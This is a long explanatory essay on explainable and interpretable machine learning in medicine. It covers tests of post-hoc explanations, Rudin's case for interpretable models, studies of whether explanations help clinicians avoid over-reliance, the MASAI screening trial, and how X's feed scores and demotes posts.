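| Immune cells | lower | higher here, though lower in many other places |
| Fat cells among tumour cells | higher | higher, very consistently |

So there was evidence against two of the three claims. It is weaker than evidence from a marker swap, because shifting the window to include one piece of tissue also removes another at the opposite edge. If the score rises, the cause might be either the added glands or the removed tissue.

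Schirris and colleagues also measured how well different explanations predicted the model's scores. They had the language model GPT-4o describe 132 small images of tissue and use each explanation to guess whether the cancer model had scored the image high or low. The table shows how often these guesses ranked a random high-scoring image above a random low-scoring one, counting ties as half.

| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 images | The 29 most extreme scores |
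|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score and cows lower it | 55% | 60% |
| Immune cells raise the score and tumour cells lower it | 38% | 11% |
| Tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it | 62% | 77% |
| The full explanation from the earlier analyses | 62% | 79% |

The nonsense explanation about camels did about as well as chance, and reversing the sensible explanation made the guesses much worse than chance, so the procedure can distinguish a good explanation from a bad one, but it can't yet separate two reasonable ones. Some of the errors may come from GPT-4o, which doesn't read medical images reliably, and asking only for "high" or "low" may hide the value of a finer explanation. But on this test, the extra detail about fat and the structure of the tumour predicted the model's scores hardly any better than one sentence about tumour cells and immune cells.

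## Could an interpretable model do the job instead?

If explanations of a black box need so much checking, a hospital might do better with a model that people can read directly. Rudin argues that if an explanation imitating a black box gave the same output for every possible patient, the hospital could use the explanation instead. Otherwise, the explanation misdescribes the black box for some patients. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, that is one patient in ten, and a doctor may not know which one. So for high-stakes decisions, people should use an interpretable model unless none is as accurate.

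Rudin suggests two ways to put this into policy. The stricter would forbid companies to deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder would require them to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She and her co-authors add in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that a plausible explanation can itself do harm, because people who are satisfied with it stop looking for an interpretable model. Grote also concludes in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) that building interpretable models is the most promising answer to opacity in medicine.

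### Would a faithful explanation replace the model?

This dilemma, like the similar one from Afroogh and colleagues, leaves out explanations that are right about a single output without reproducing the whole model. Rudin herself describes such a case. A lender might refuse a loan if the applicant has at least four bad past trades, or a recent missed payment and a high share of late ones, or meets any of several hundred other conditions. An applicant with four bad trades needs to hear only about those, because they are enough for a refusal whatever else is in her file. That explanation is short and exactly right, but no lender could use it in place of the full list to decide on loans.

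Rudin could reply that this works only because the list consists of readable conditions. An equally conclusive claim about a deep network would require proof that a cloudy patch guarantees a high score whatever the other pixels look like, which is very hard for a large network. Deleting the patch and rerunning the network proves much less, but *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that such local findings are useful because they suggest hypotheses to test.

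Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned SHAP explanations into predictors by averaging each feature's contributions to the predictions into a curve and adding up the curves. On real datasets, the rebuilt predictors reproduced only about 80 per cent of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, but they ranked 89.5 per cent of pairs correctly by the actual outcome, compared with 91.7 per cent for the black boxes. A readable model of the same general form, trained directly on the data, ranked 90.0 per cent correctly.

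These figures support Rudin's advice better than her dilemma does. The explanations were often inaccurate about the black box, but a readable model performed within 1.7 points of it. The case for interpretable models therefore depends on how much that difference in accuracy matters for patients.

### Point scores

Doctors have used point-score systems, one kind of interpretable model, for decades. Each finding adds or subtracts a small whole number, and the total corresponds to a level of risk. CURB-65, which Wei Shen Lim and colleagues published in 2003, estimates the risk of death from pneumonia with five questions. Here is the score for an invented patient.

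| Question | Patient | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Newly confused? | no | 0 |
| Blood urea above 7 mmol/L? | 9.1 | 1 |
| At least 30 breaths a minute? | 24 | 0 |
| Blood pressure below 90 (upper) or at most 60 (lower)? | 118/70 | 0 |
| Aged 65 or over? | 71 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **2** |

About 9 per cent of patients with two points died within a month, compared with 1.5 per cent of those with none or one and 22 per cent of those with three or more. Anyone can see that this patient would have been in the lowest group without the urea result. Her doctor can also see that the score leaves out her oxygen level, and can allow for it. Rudin points out that judges who use COMPAS may not realise that it does not include the seriousness of the current crime.

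CURB-65 is crude. A patient gains a point on her 65th birthday, and slight confusion counts as much as severe confusion. Software can search for better scores. Rudin's group wrote a program that considers whole numbers from −10 to 10 for every feature and minimises

prediction error + λ × (number of features used),

where λ sets how much error the developer will accept to drop a feature. The search is hard because whole numbers can't be adjusted smoothly as a network's weights can. Before using the program, one of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a score by adding, removing and rounding features himself.

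### Additive models

A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves, so that risk can rise gradually with age or fall and then rise with blood pressure. This is the kind of model in which Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again. It computes

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … ,

where *p* is the risk, *b* is a starting value, and each *f* is a curve that the training procedure learned for one feature. If *b* is −2.2 and a patient's age, breathing rate and temperature contribute +0.9, +0.5 and −0.3, the total is −1.1, which corresponds to a risk of 25 per cent. These contributions need no approximation, because the model adds up exactly these numbers.

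Adding up separate curves can't capture a feature whose effect depends on another feature. Developers can include terms for pairs of features, and people can inspect each term as a contour map. In tests by Koike (2026), in *BAM*, adding pairs reduced the typical error in predicting hourly bicycle rentals from about 100 rentals to 49 for the Explainable Boosting Machine, a widely used additive model. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where the outcome depends on many features in combination, although they remain competitive on small tables.

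### Prototypes and concepts

Pixels don't have meanings of their own, so a curve for each pixel would explain nothing. In 2019, Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, including Rudin, designed a network that compares parts of an image with stored patches of training images, called prototypes. To classify a bird, it finds the part of the image most similar to each prototype, such as a sparrow's head or throat, then adds up the similarities, each multiplied by a weight. These comparisons are a step in the network's own computation.

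In 2021, Alina Barnett and colleagues, again including Rudin, adapted the design for mammograms. Their system, IAIA-BL, compares the edge of a breast mass with prototypes of smooth, blurred and spiky edges, then converts the resulting scores into a score for malignancy. A spiky edge is a warning sign for cancer. Radiologists had marked the relevant area on some of the training images, and the training procedure penalised the network for relying on other areas.

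Concept-based networks work similarly but without the stored patches. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2020) trained one to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. It first estimates clinical findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, then computes the grade from those estimates alone. If the network wrongly reports a bone spur, a radiologist can correct the estimate and get a new grade.

### Why one dataset can support many good models

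It may seem surprising that a simple model could match a complex one. Rudin's explanation uses the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a chosen tolerance ε, the set contains every model *f* with

error(*f*) ≤ lowest achievable error + ε.

Suppose breathing rate and oxygen level nearly always change together in a hospital's records. A model can use either or both and predict almost equally well. With dozens of related features and a limited number of patients, an enormous number of different models may be about equally accurate. Rudin argues that such a large and varied set probably includes some simple models. This is a good reason to search for one, though the search may fail. The argument is less persuasive for raw pixels than for tables whose columns already have meanings.

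*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that different ways of training additive models revealed different patterns, and *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can have clearly different curves. A readable model may therefore show exactly how it reaches a score and still be a poor guide to what makes patients ill. A patient's score, and the reasons for it, could also depend on which of several equally good models the hospital chose.

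Rudin regards this freedom as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes the most sense to them. In the pneumonia case, they could reject any model that treated asthma as protective. That helps when the experts are right, but if they are mistaken about a disease, they could just as easily choose a model that confirms their mistake.

### How much accuracy does readability cost?

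On tabular data, an interpretable model is often almost as accurate as a black box. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a defendant, while Rudin's three readable rules use only age, sex and prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. The shorter model may do better in practice because people make typing errors. If they enter 1 per cent of facts wrongly, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 facts will contain a mistake, compared with about 3 per cent of forms with three facts.

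Average results can hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms, with 1 being perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.70 and XGBoost, a black box made of many decision trees, scored 0.72. On another, logistic regression scored 0.36 and XGBoost 0.97, but a single decision tree reached 0.93. On a third, XGBoost scored 0.64 and the single tree 0.45.

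A developer who has tried one interpretable model hasn't shown that a black box is necessary. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For classification, it found no stable ranking of the methods, and a dataset's measurable characteristics didn't reliably predict which would do best. Developers therefore have to try several, and the methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train.

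Rudin wrote in 2018 that no algorithm clearly dominated on tables with meaningful features. That claim has become harder to defend. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets, kept the 51 that best represented real prediction tasks, and started a public ranking of models. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the company's newest system leads that ranking. The system is a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance on artificial tables. It reads a user's labelled records and then predicts new cases. It beat the best model of any other type in 96 per cent of comparisons.

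But a win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning model is. A model that always ranks 90.1 per cent of pairs correctly would win every comparison with one that always ranks 90.0 per cent correctly. The company also ran these tests itself, and the losing model was another neural network. A hospital needs to know how many more of its patients the black box would classify correctly than a good additive model would. Rudin's milder rule would require the seller to provide that kind of comparison.

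Comparing models on fixed datasets may also understate what readable models offer. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models revealed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

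On some image tasks, prototype networks have been nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. In classifying 200 species of birds, a prototype network was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network it was built from. Barnett and colleagues found no loss in performance when classifying the edges of breast masses, though this is only part of deciding whether a mass is cancer. In the knee study, the concept-based network's typical error was about 0.42 of a grade, against 0.44 for a standard network.

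On text, the simplest readable models are more clearly behind black boxes. In 2012, Sida Wang and Christopher Manning built a model that judged whether film reviews were favourable by adding up a weight for each word and pair of words. It was right about 91 per cent of the time. Fine-tuned language models later reached about 95 per cent on the same reviews, cutting the errors by nearly half. In 2025, Chung-En Sun and colleagues narrowed such gaps by having a language model score each text on readable concepts and then adding up the scores. On short film reviews, this method was right about 94 per cent of the time, against about 95 per cent for a comparable black box. The final sum is easy to read, but the language model that scores the concepts is still opaque.

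### When the readable parts mislead

Even when a network does compute its answer from a similarity, "similar" may not mean what a doctor thinks it means. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues found that carefully designed noise, and even the faint traces left by ordinary image compression, could change which patches the bird network treated as alike, although the pictures looked the same to a person. A mammogram system might match two masses because the same scanner produced both images, while the radiologist assumes it matched their spiky edges.

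Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that a network's concept scores, too, may encode more than the named concepts. For instance, a network assessing knee images might score a bone spur at 0.81 for images from one clinic and 0.83 for images from another. A reader would take both scores to mean "probably a spur", but the model's next step could use the difference to identify the clinic. Rounding the scores to yes or no would prevent this, but might reduce accuracy.

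*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) observes that many designs presented as inherently interpretable later turned out to give unfaithful explanations. Its example is attention weights in language models. Researchers used to read them as showing which words mattered, but experiments later cast doubt on this. *XNNTab* may deserve similar caution. Its network came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets, but it builds its predictions from sparse-autoencoder features, and such features can change from one training run to the next.

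Additive models and point scores don't have this problem, because their inputs already have agreed meanings. But people may be able to read these models and still not make sense of them. Koike argues that the curves of current additive models are often too jagged to compare with medical knowledge, and proposes building models only from smooth hills and valleys. On the bicycle data, this raised the typical error from 49 to 66 rentals. So even among interpretable models, choosing one that people can actually check, rather than only read in principle, can mean accepting larger errors. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites a study by Bell and colleagues of two areas of public policy, in which interpretable models were not necessarily easier to explain than black boxes.

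### Language models in diagnosis

General-purpose language models are the hardest case for Rudin's proposal. A doctor uses CURB-65 after diagnosing pneumonia and measuring five things, whereas a language model can start from a patient's own description of her symptoms, ask questions, suggest tests and choose among thousands of diseases. In 2025, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested such a system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It diagnosed about 80 per cent of them correctly. Experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent, but they had to work without reference books, internet searches or colleagues, so the comparison overstates the system's advantage.

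There is no obvious list of features for a point score to use here, and the reasons a language model gives for its answer may not be the ones that produced it. A hospital could instead have the language model read a patient's notes and fill in the five answers for CURB-65, quoting the sentence each came from. Adding up the points would then give the score, and a doctor could check every step that matters. But this works only for questions that already have a good score, and a language model that never considered a rare disease would not suggest a score for it.

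Rudin's proposal is strongest when a model uses a moderate number of meaningful facts to predict an outcome such as death from pneumonia, loan default or rearrest. For these predictions, a seller who offers only a black box should have to show what advantage it has over an interpretable model. For narrow image tasks, interpretable networks can be nearly as accurate as black boxes, but someone has to test whether their prototypes and concepts mean what they appear to mean. For open-ended diagnosis from conversation and free text, nobody appears to have shown an interpretable model that matches the best language models. Her rule would permit a black box there, and the hospital would have to judge it by what happens when doctors use it.

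## Do explanations improve doctors' decisions?

An explanation can describe a model faithfully without helping the doctor who reads it. To test whether it helps, researchers can show some doctors a model's output alone and others the same output with an explanation, then compare their diagnoses. The cases in which the model is wrong matter most, because doctors are a safeguard only if they catch some of its mistakes.

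### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no diagnoses for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. The table shows what a doctor might do with no explanation and with each of two kinds of explanation.

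| | Accepts correct advice | Rejects correct advice (under-reliance) | Accepts wrong advice (over-reliance) | Rejects wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 76 |
| Revealing explanation | 68 | 12 | 6 | 14 | 82 |

The persuasive explanation makes the doctor more likely to accept the model's advice, whether it is right or wrong. She makes six more right decisions than before, but she also accepts 16 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 10. If the model were right about only 50 patients and she accepted the same proportions of right and wrong advice, the persuasive explanation would reduce her right decisions from about 63 to 55. So an experiment with a fairly accurate model can make an explanation look helpful even if it only persuades.

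Unless a doctor records her own diagnosis before seeing the model's, researchers can't tell whether she followed the model or already agreed with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when someone switches from a correct decision to the model's wrong one.

### Doctors make both mistakes

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to a language model helps physicians work through written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had an hour for up to six cases. The median score for reasoning was 76 per cent among physicians with the model and 74 per cent among those with only the usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without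 it. The physicians with access had either rejected a lot of good advice or never got it out of the model.

Radiologists in another experiment made the opposite mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

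A more accurate model can make over-reliance worse. Buijsman describes a study by Dell'Acqua of 181 professional recruiters who assessed job candidates with AI help. Recruiters whose model was right 85 per cent of the time put in less effort and did worse than those whose model was right 75 per cent of the time. An explanation might keep a doctor using an accurate model alert, or it might give her another reason not to examine the case herself.

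### Biased models and image explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a known fault. They had 457 US hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, look at the chest X-rays, and judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

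Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without AI, then saw a standard model's predictions for three patients and a systematically biased model's predictions for three others. About half the clinicians also got image-based explanations of the predictions. Accuracy without AI was 73.0 per cent, and the table shows percentage-point changes from that level.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
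|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did a lot of harm, and the explanations did not clearly reduce it. Their estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even 7.2 points would not have offset the harm.

The explanations had exposed the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Similar maps helped DeGrave and colleagues discover that their COVID-19 networks used the side markers, but those researchers were looking for faults and could edit the images to test their suspicions. A clinician with one patient is looking for a diagnosis, and may not consider that a bright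 patch on a rib could indicate a fault in the model.

A smaller study also found little benefit from a saliency map. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with a model's prediction, then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction. Adding the map brought it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant improvement.

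### Experiments in which explanations helped

Explanations in the doctor's own professional terms have done better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Detailed explanations designed for dermatology raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) by 2.8 percentage points compared with AI that gave no explanation. This gain is small, about half an image per dermatologist, but would matter across thousands of patients. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the AI, which is good only if the AI is reliable.

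*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed experiments with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of these tested whether explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found a decline. This count gives small studies the same weight as large ones, and the review defined explanation broadly.

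Three studies in the review found that explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong, because they persuaded clinicians to accept its mistakes. Two of these studies were also among the five that found an overall improvement. The persuasive explanation in the invented table shows the same pattern. Some positive studies could not have detected this pattern. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, tested only correct advice.

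### Reasons written by a language model

A doctor can check a written argument against the patient's record more easily than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether written explanations improve diagnosis. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists worked either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed.

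| What the radiologists saw | How often GPT-4 was right | Gain over no AI, in points | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first | 2.5 (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

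Step-by-step reasons also beat a diagnosis with little explanation by 7.2 points. The figures only partly support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasons help physicians find and correct a model's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as with little or no explanation. They followed correct ones somewhat more often with step-by-step reasons, 91 to 94 per cent of the time compared with 81 to 90 per cent.

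GPT-4 was also right about one more case in 20 when it wrote out its reasons, which could account for much of the 7.2 points. After adjusting for this, the researchers still found an advantage for step-by-step reasons. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the reasons had no significant effect. They point out that this also removed the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

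The list of five diagnoses was surprisingly bad at preventing over-reliance. Listing alternatives is standard medical practice, meant to stop doctors from settling on an answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stopped thinking of other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) distinguishes more clearly between persuading people to follow advice and helping them judge it. Participants got a model's overall advice, either alone or with a written explanation, a breakdown by type of input, or both. Appropriate reliance was 61.8 per cent with the overall advice alone and 66.9 per cent with both additions. It was higher because participants followed the advice more often; they were no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. More trust helped here because the model had been right about two-thirds of the times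 participants overruled it, but it would not have helped with a worse model.

### Citations

A citation is meant to justify the model's answer rather than explain what caused it. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches medical literature and answers dermatology questions with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing the system's answer. They also judged whether each source supported that answer.

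The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the system | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| System right, physician first wrong: she switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| System wrong, physician first right: she kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

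Physicians had good reason to trust an answer that a citation seemed to support. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought a citation supported the answer, the system was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent otherwise. But relying on citations this way gave physicians almost no protection against a wrong answer with a plausible source.

The experiment doesn't show how the physicians would have done without citations, since everyone saw them. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to think the source supported it, and the figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Even so, reading the source is the check a careful doctor is supposed to make, and in 15 of 23 cases physicians who read it still gave up a correct answer.

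More reasoning from the model may not make up for bad advice either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased answers greatly reduced the benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

### Telling doctors when to doubt

A warning that the model could be wrong may help a doctor more than an explanation of its reasons. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this in a randomised trial. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

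The trial's control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The signals did not explain how ChatGPT had reached its recommendation. The trial did not compare the signals with an explanation, so it can't show which works better. The signals would also fail whenever all the models made the same mistake, which is likely if they were trained on similar texts.

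### What a large trial can show

A hospital can also test an opaque system on patients without explaining its reasoning. Researchers in Sweden did this in the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that in the other group, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The ASCO Post adds that the program highlighted suspicious findings.

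Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the trial's results for its main outcome, interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
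| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

AusDoc's headline overstates the result, because the 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers set out to show that the rate would be at most 20 per cent higher with AI, and they did. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant.

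For a hospital deciding whether to use such a program, MASAI is much stronger evidence than the experiments on explanations. It counted cancers in real patients, whereas only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. But MASAI did not test the program without its highlighting, so it can't show how much the highlighting contributed.

### Faults that a trial can miss

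A trial tests one version of a system in one setting. Women joined MASAI between April 2021 and December 2022, and the results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. The trial used Transpara 1.7.0, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). A hospital that installs a later version or buys a new scanner has to assume that the results still hold, which can be risky, as the COVID-19 networks' poor results at new hospitals showed.

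A trial can also be too small to reveal harm to a rare group. Suppose that 1 per cent of the women in MASAI had an unusual feature that caused the program to make errors. That would be about 530 women in the AI group, and at the usual rate one of them would have an interval cancer. If the program tripled their risk, there would be two more, which nobody would notice in an AI group that had about 82 interval cancers in total. Gommers and colleagues found a consistent improvement in sensitivity across ages and levels of breast density, but they could only check groups that someone had thought to define and that had enough cancers to count. The concern is realistic because, according to the radiology society statement *Inequity in imaging*, AI tools work better for the groups they were trained on.

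A radiologist also cannot learn from a trial whether the program is wrong about the mammogram she is reading. Screening with AI still missed about one cancer in five.

Explanations could help with the first two problems if developers use them. A developer who learns from an explanation that a model responds to a scanner's marker knows to retest the model before a hospital changes scanners. Monitoring would reveal the problem only after the change. To help an individual patient, an explanation would have to help her doctor recognise a mistake, and the experiments so far give little reason to expect that.

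### What patients need to know

In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) imagines a patient with a lung nodule. The software gives the nodule an 87 per cent probability of being malignant and supplies a heat map. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist realises she can't explain.

Ankolekar argues that patients typically need to know what matters for their own situation rather than how an algorithm works. A useful explanation would cover what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its important limitations, and the alternatives. The radiologist might say that the software's result points towards a biopsy, that about 87 of 100 nodules with this score are cancer, that the software is less reliable in people with old lung scars, and that she could instead repeat the scan in three months. She would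 need good validation data to say this truthfully.

This argument is about what would serve patients, which may differ from what they ask for. According to Ankolekar, patient advocates have complained that explanations tend to reflect the priorities of developers and regulators. She wants developers to involve patients in designing explanations and to check afterwards whether patients can answer basic questions about the recommendation. Many patients would find even a short explanation hard to follow. Between 22 and 58 per cent of EU citizens report difficulty with the health information they need, and too much technical detail can lead patients to leave the decision to the doctor.

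In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, an online survey in the United States, 524 respondents recalled discussing information from AI with their doctors. About 58 per cent of them described the doctor's reaction as collaborative or positive, though the sample was mostly male and not representative.

There is also some evidence that people without medical training can use a model's reasons to catch its mistakes. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied how lay people understand radiology reports. In some cases, the reader's first judgement and the AI's prediction were both wrong, but the reader switched to the correct answer after seeing the explanation for the prediction. Understanding a report is easier than choosing a treatment, but a patient who can see that the model's reasons don't fit her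 report can ask her doctor about the mismatch.

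## How does a platform classify and rank posts, and what can it explain?

A doctor who uses a classifier usually looks at one score for one patient. When someone opens a social media app, software predicts how she would react to each of many posts, combines those predictions with the results of other classifiers, and picks a few dozen posts to show her. No single model determines the order, so anyone explaining a feed has to specify which step they are explaining.

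### From thousands of posts to a feed

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its "For You" feed. The documentation that X (2026) released in May describes roughly these steps:

1. The software gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers that resemble what she has reacted to before. It throws out duplicates, old posts, posts from accounts she has blocked, and posts containing words she has muted.
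2. For each remaining post, a neural network predicts the probability of 15 reactions by this user. They include liking, replying and sharing, but also blocking the author and reporting the post.
3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Reactions such as likes have positive weights, and reactions such as reports have negative ones.
4. It lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts by strangers, and sorts the posts by score.
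5. It takes the posts at the top and removes any that X has classified as spam or gore, for example.

The network in step 2 is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It bases its predictions on what the user has recently done. In January, Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reported that this history covered the last 128 posts the user engaged with. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature, so programmers no longer specify which properties make a post relevant, and the network learns this from users' behaviour instead.

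The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives figures for the version that X published in August 2026. It relies on an AI-assisted reading of the code, so some details may be wrong. The software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring, and shows 35. The other 15 are spares in case the last check removes some posts. In this version, the network predicts about 60 things per post, up from 15 earlier.

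### A worked example

Suppose a much simpler platform predicts only three reactions, and weights a like at 1, a reply at 10, and a long view at 2. Two posts are candidates for the top of one user's feed.

| | Like | Reply | Long view | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 | 0.20 × 2 = 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Post B | 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.50 | 0.90 |

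Post A comes first, although the user is three times as likely to like post B and more likely to spend a long time on it. With any reply weight below 7.5, post B would come first. The company chose the weight of 10, which doesn't follow from any fact about the user or the posts.

Suppose a content classifier gives post A a high score for hate speech, and the platform halves the ranking score of such posts. Post A's ranking score falls to 0.50, so post B comes first. The user sees only the resulting order and can't tell from it that a classifier was involved.

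Post A's author can't tell whether the classifier demoted it either. If another user had only a 3 per cent chance of replying to post A, and all the other probabilities were unchanged, the post would score 0.80 and come second for her even without the classifier. A post may reach few people because it was demoted or because the platform predicted that users wouldn't be interested, and the number of views doesn't show which.

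### Demotion without a label

Platforms can also subtract points instead of multiplying the score. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, quotes a simplified formula by Luke Thorburn and colleagues:

value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait).

The positive terms in the formula predict what the user will do, while the negative terms come from content classifiers, which estimate what kind of post it is. Brown uses the formula to show that platforms don't rank by engagement alone.

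Under this formula, a post with a 5 per cent probability of being clickbait loses half a point, and one with a 50 per cent probability loses five. Every post loses points in proportion to its classifier score, with no threshold above which it counts as clickbait. If an author asks whether the platform labelled her post as clickbait, the platform could truthfully answer "no", even though the classifier lowered the post's ranking. She would learn more by asking how many points the post lost because of the classifier.

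### What a viewer sees, demotion and removal

A platform makes several decisions about the same post, and they affect different people. When it ranks candidates for one user, it decides what that user sees. If it ranks a post low, the author loses one reader, but other users may still see the post at the top. When it demotes a post, it lowers the post's score for many users at once, so the author may lose most of their audience without knowing it. When it removes a post, nobody can see it, and the author can usually discover the removal by looking for the post.

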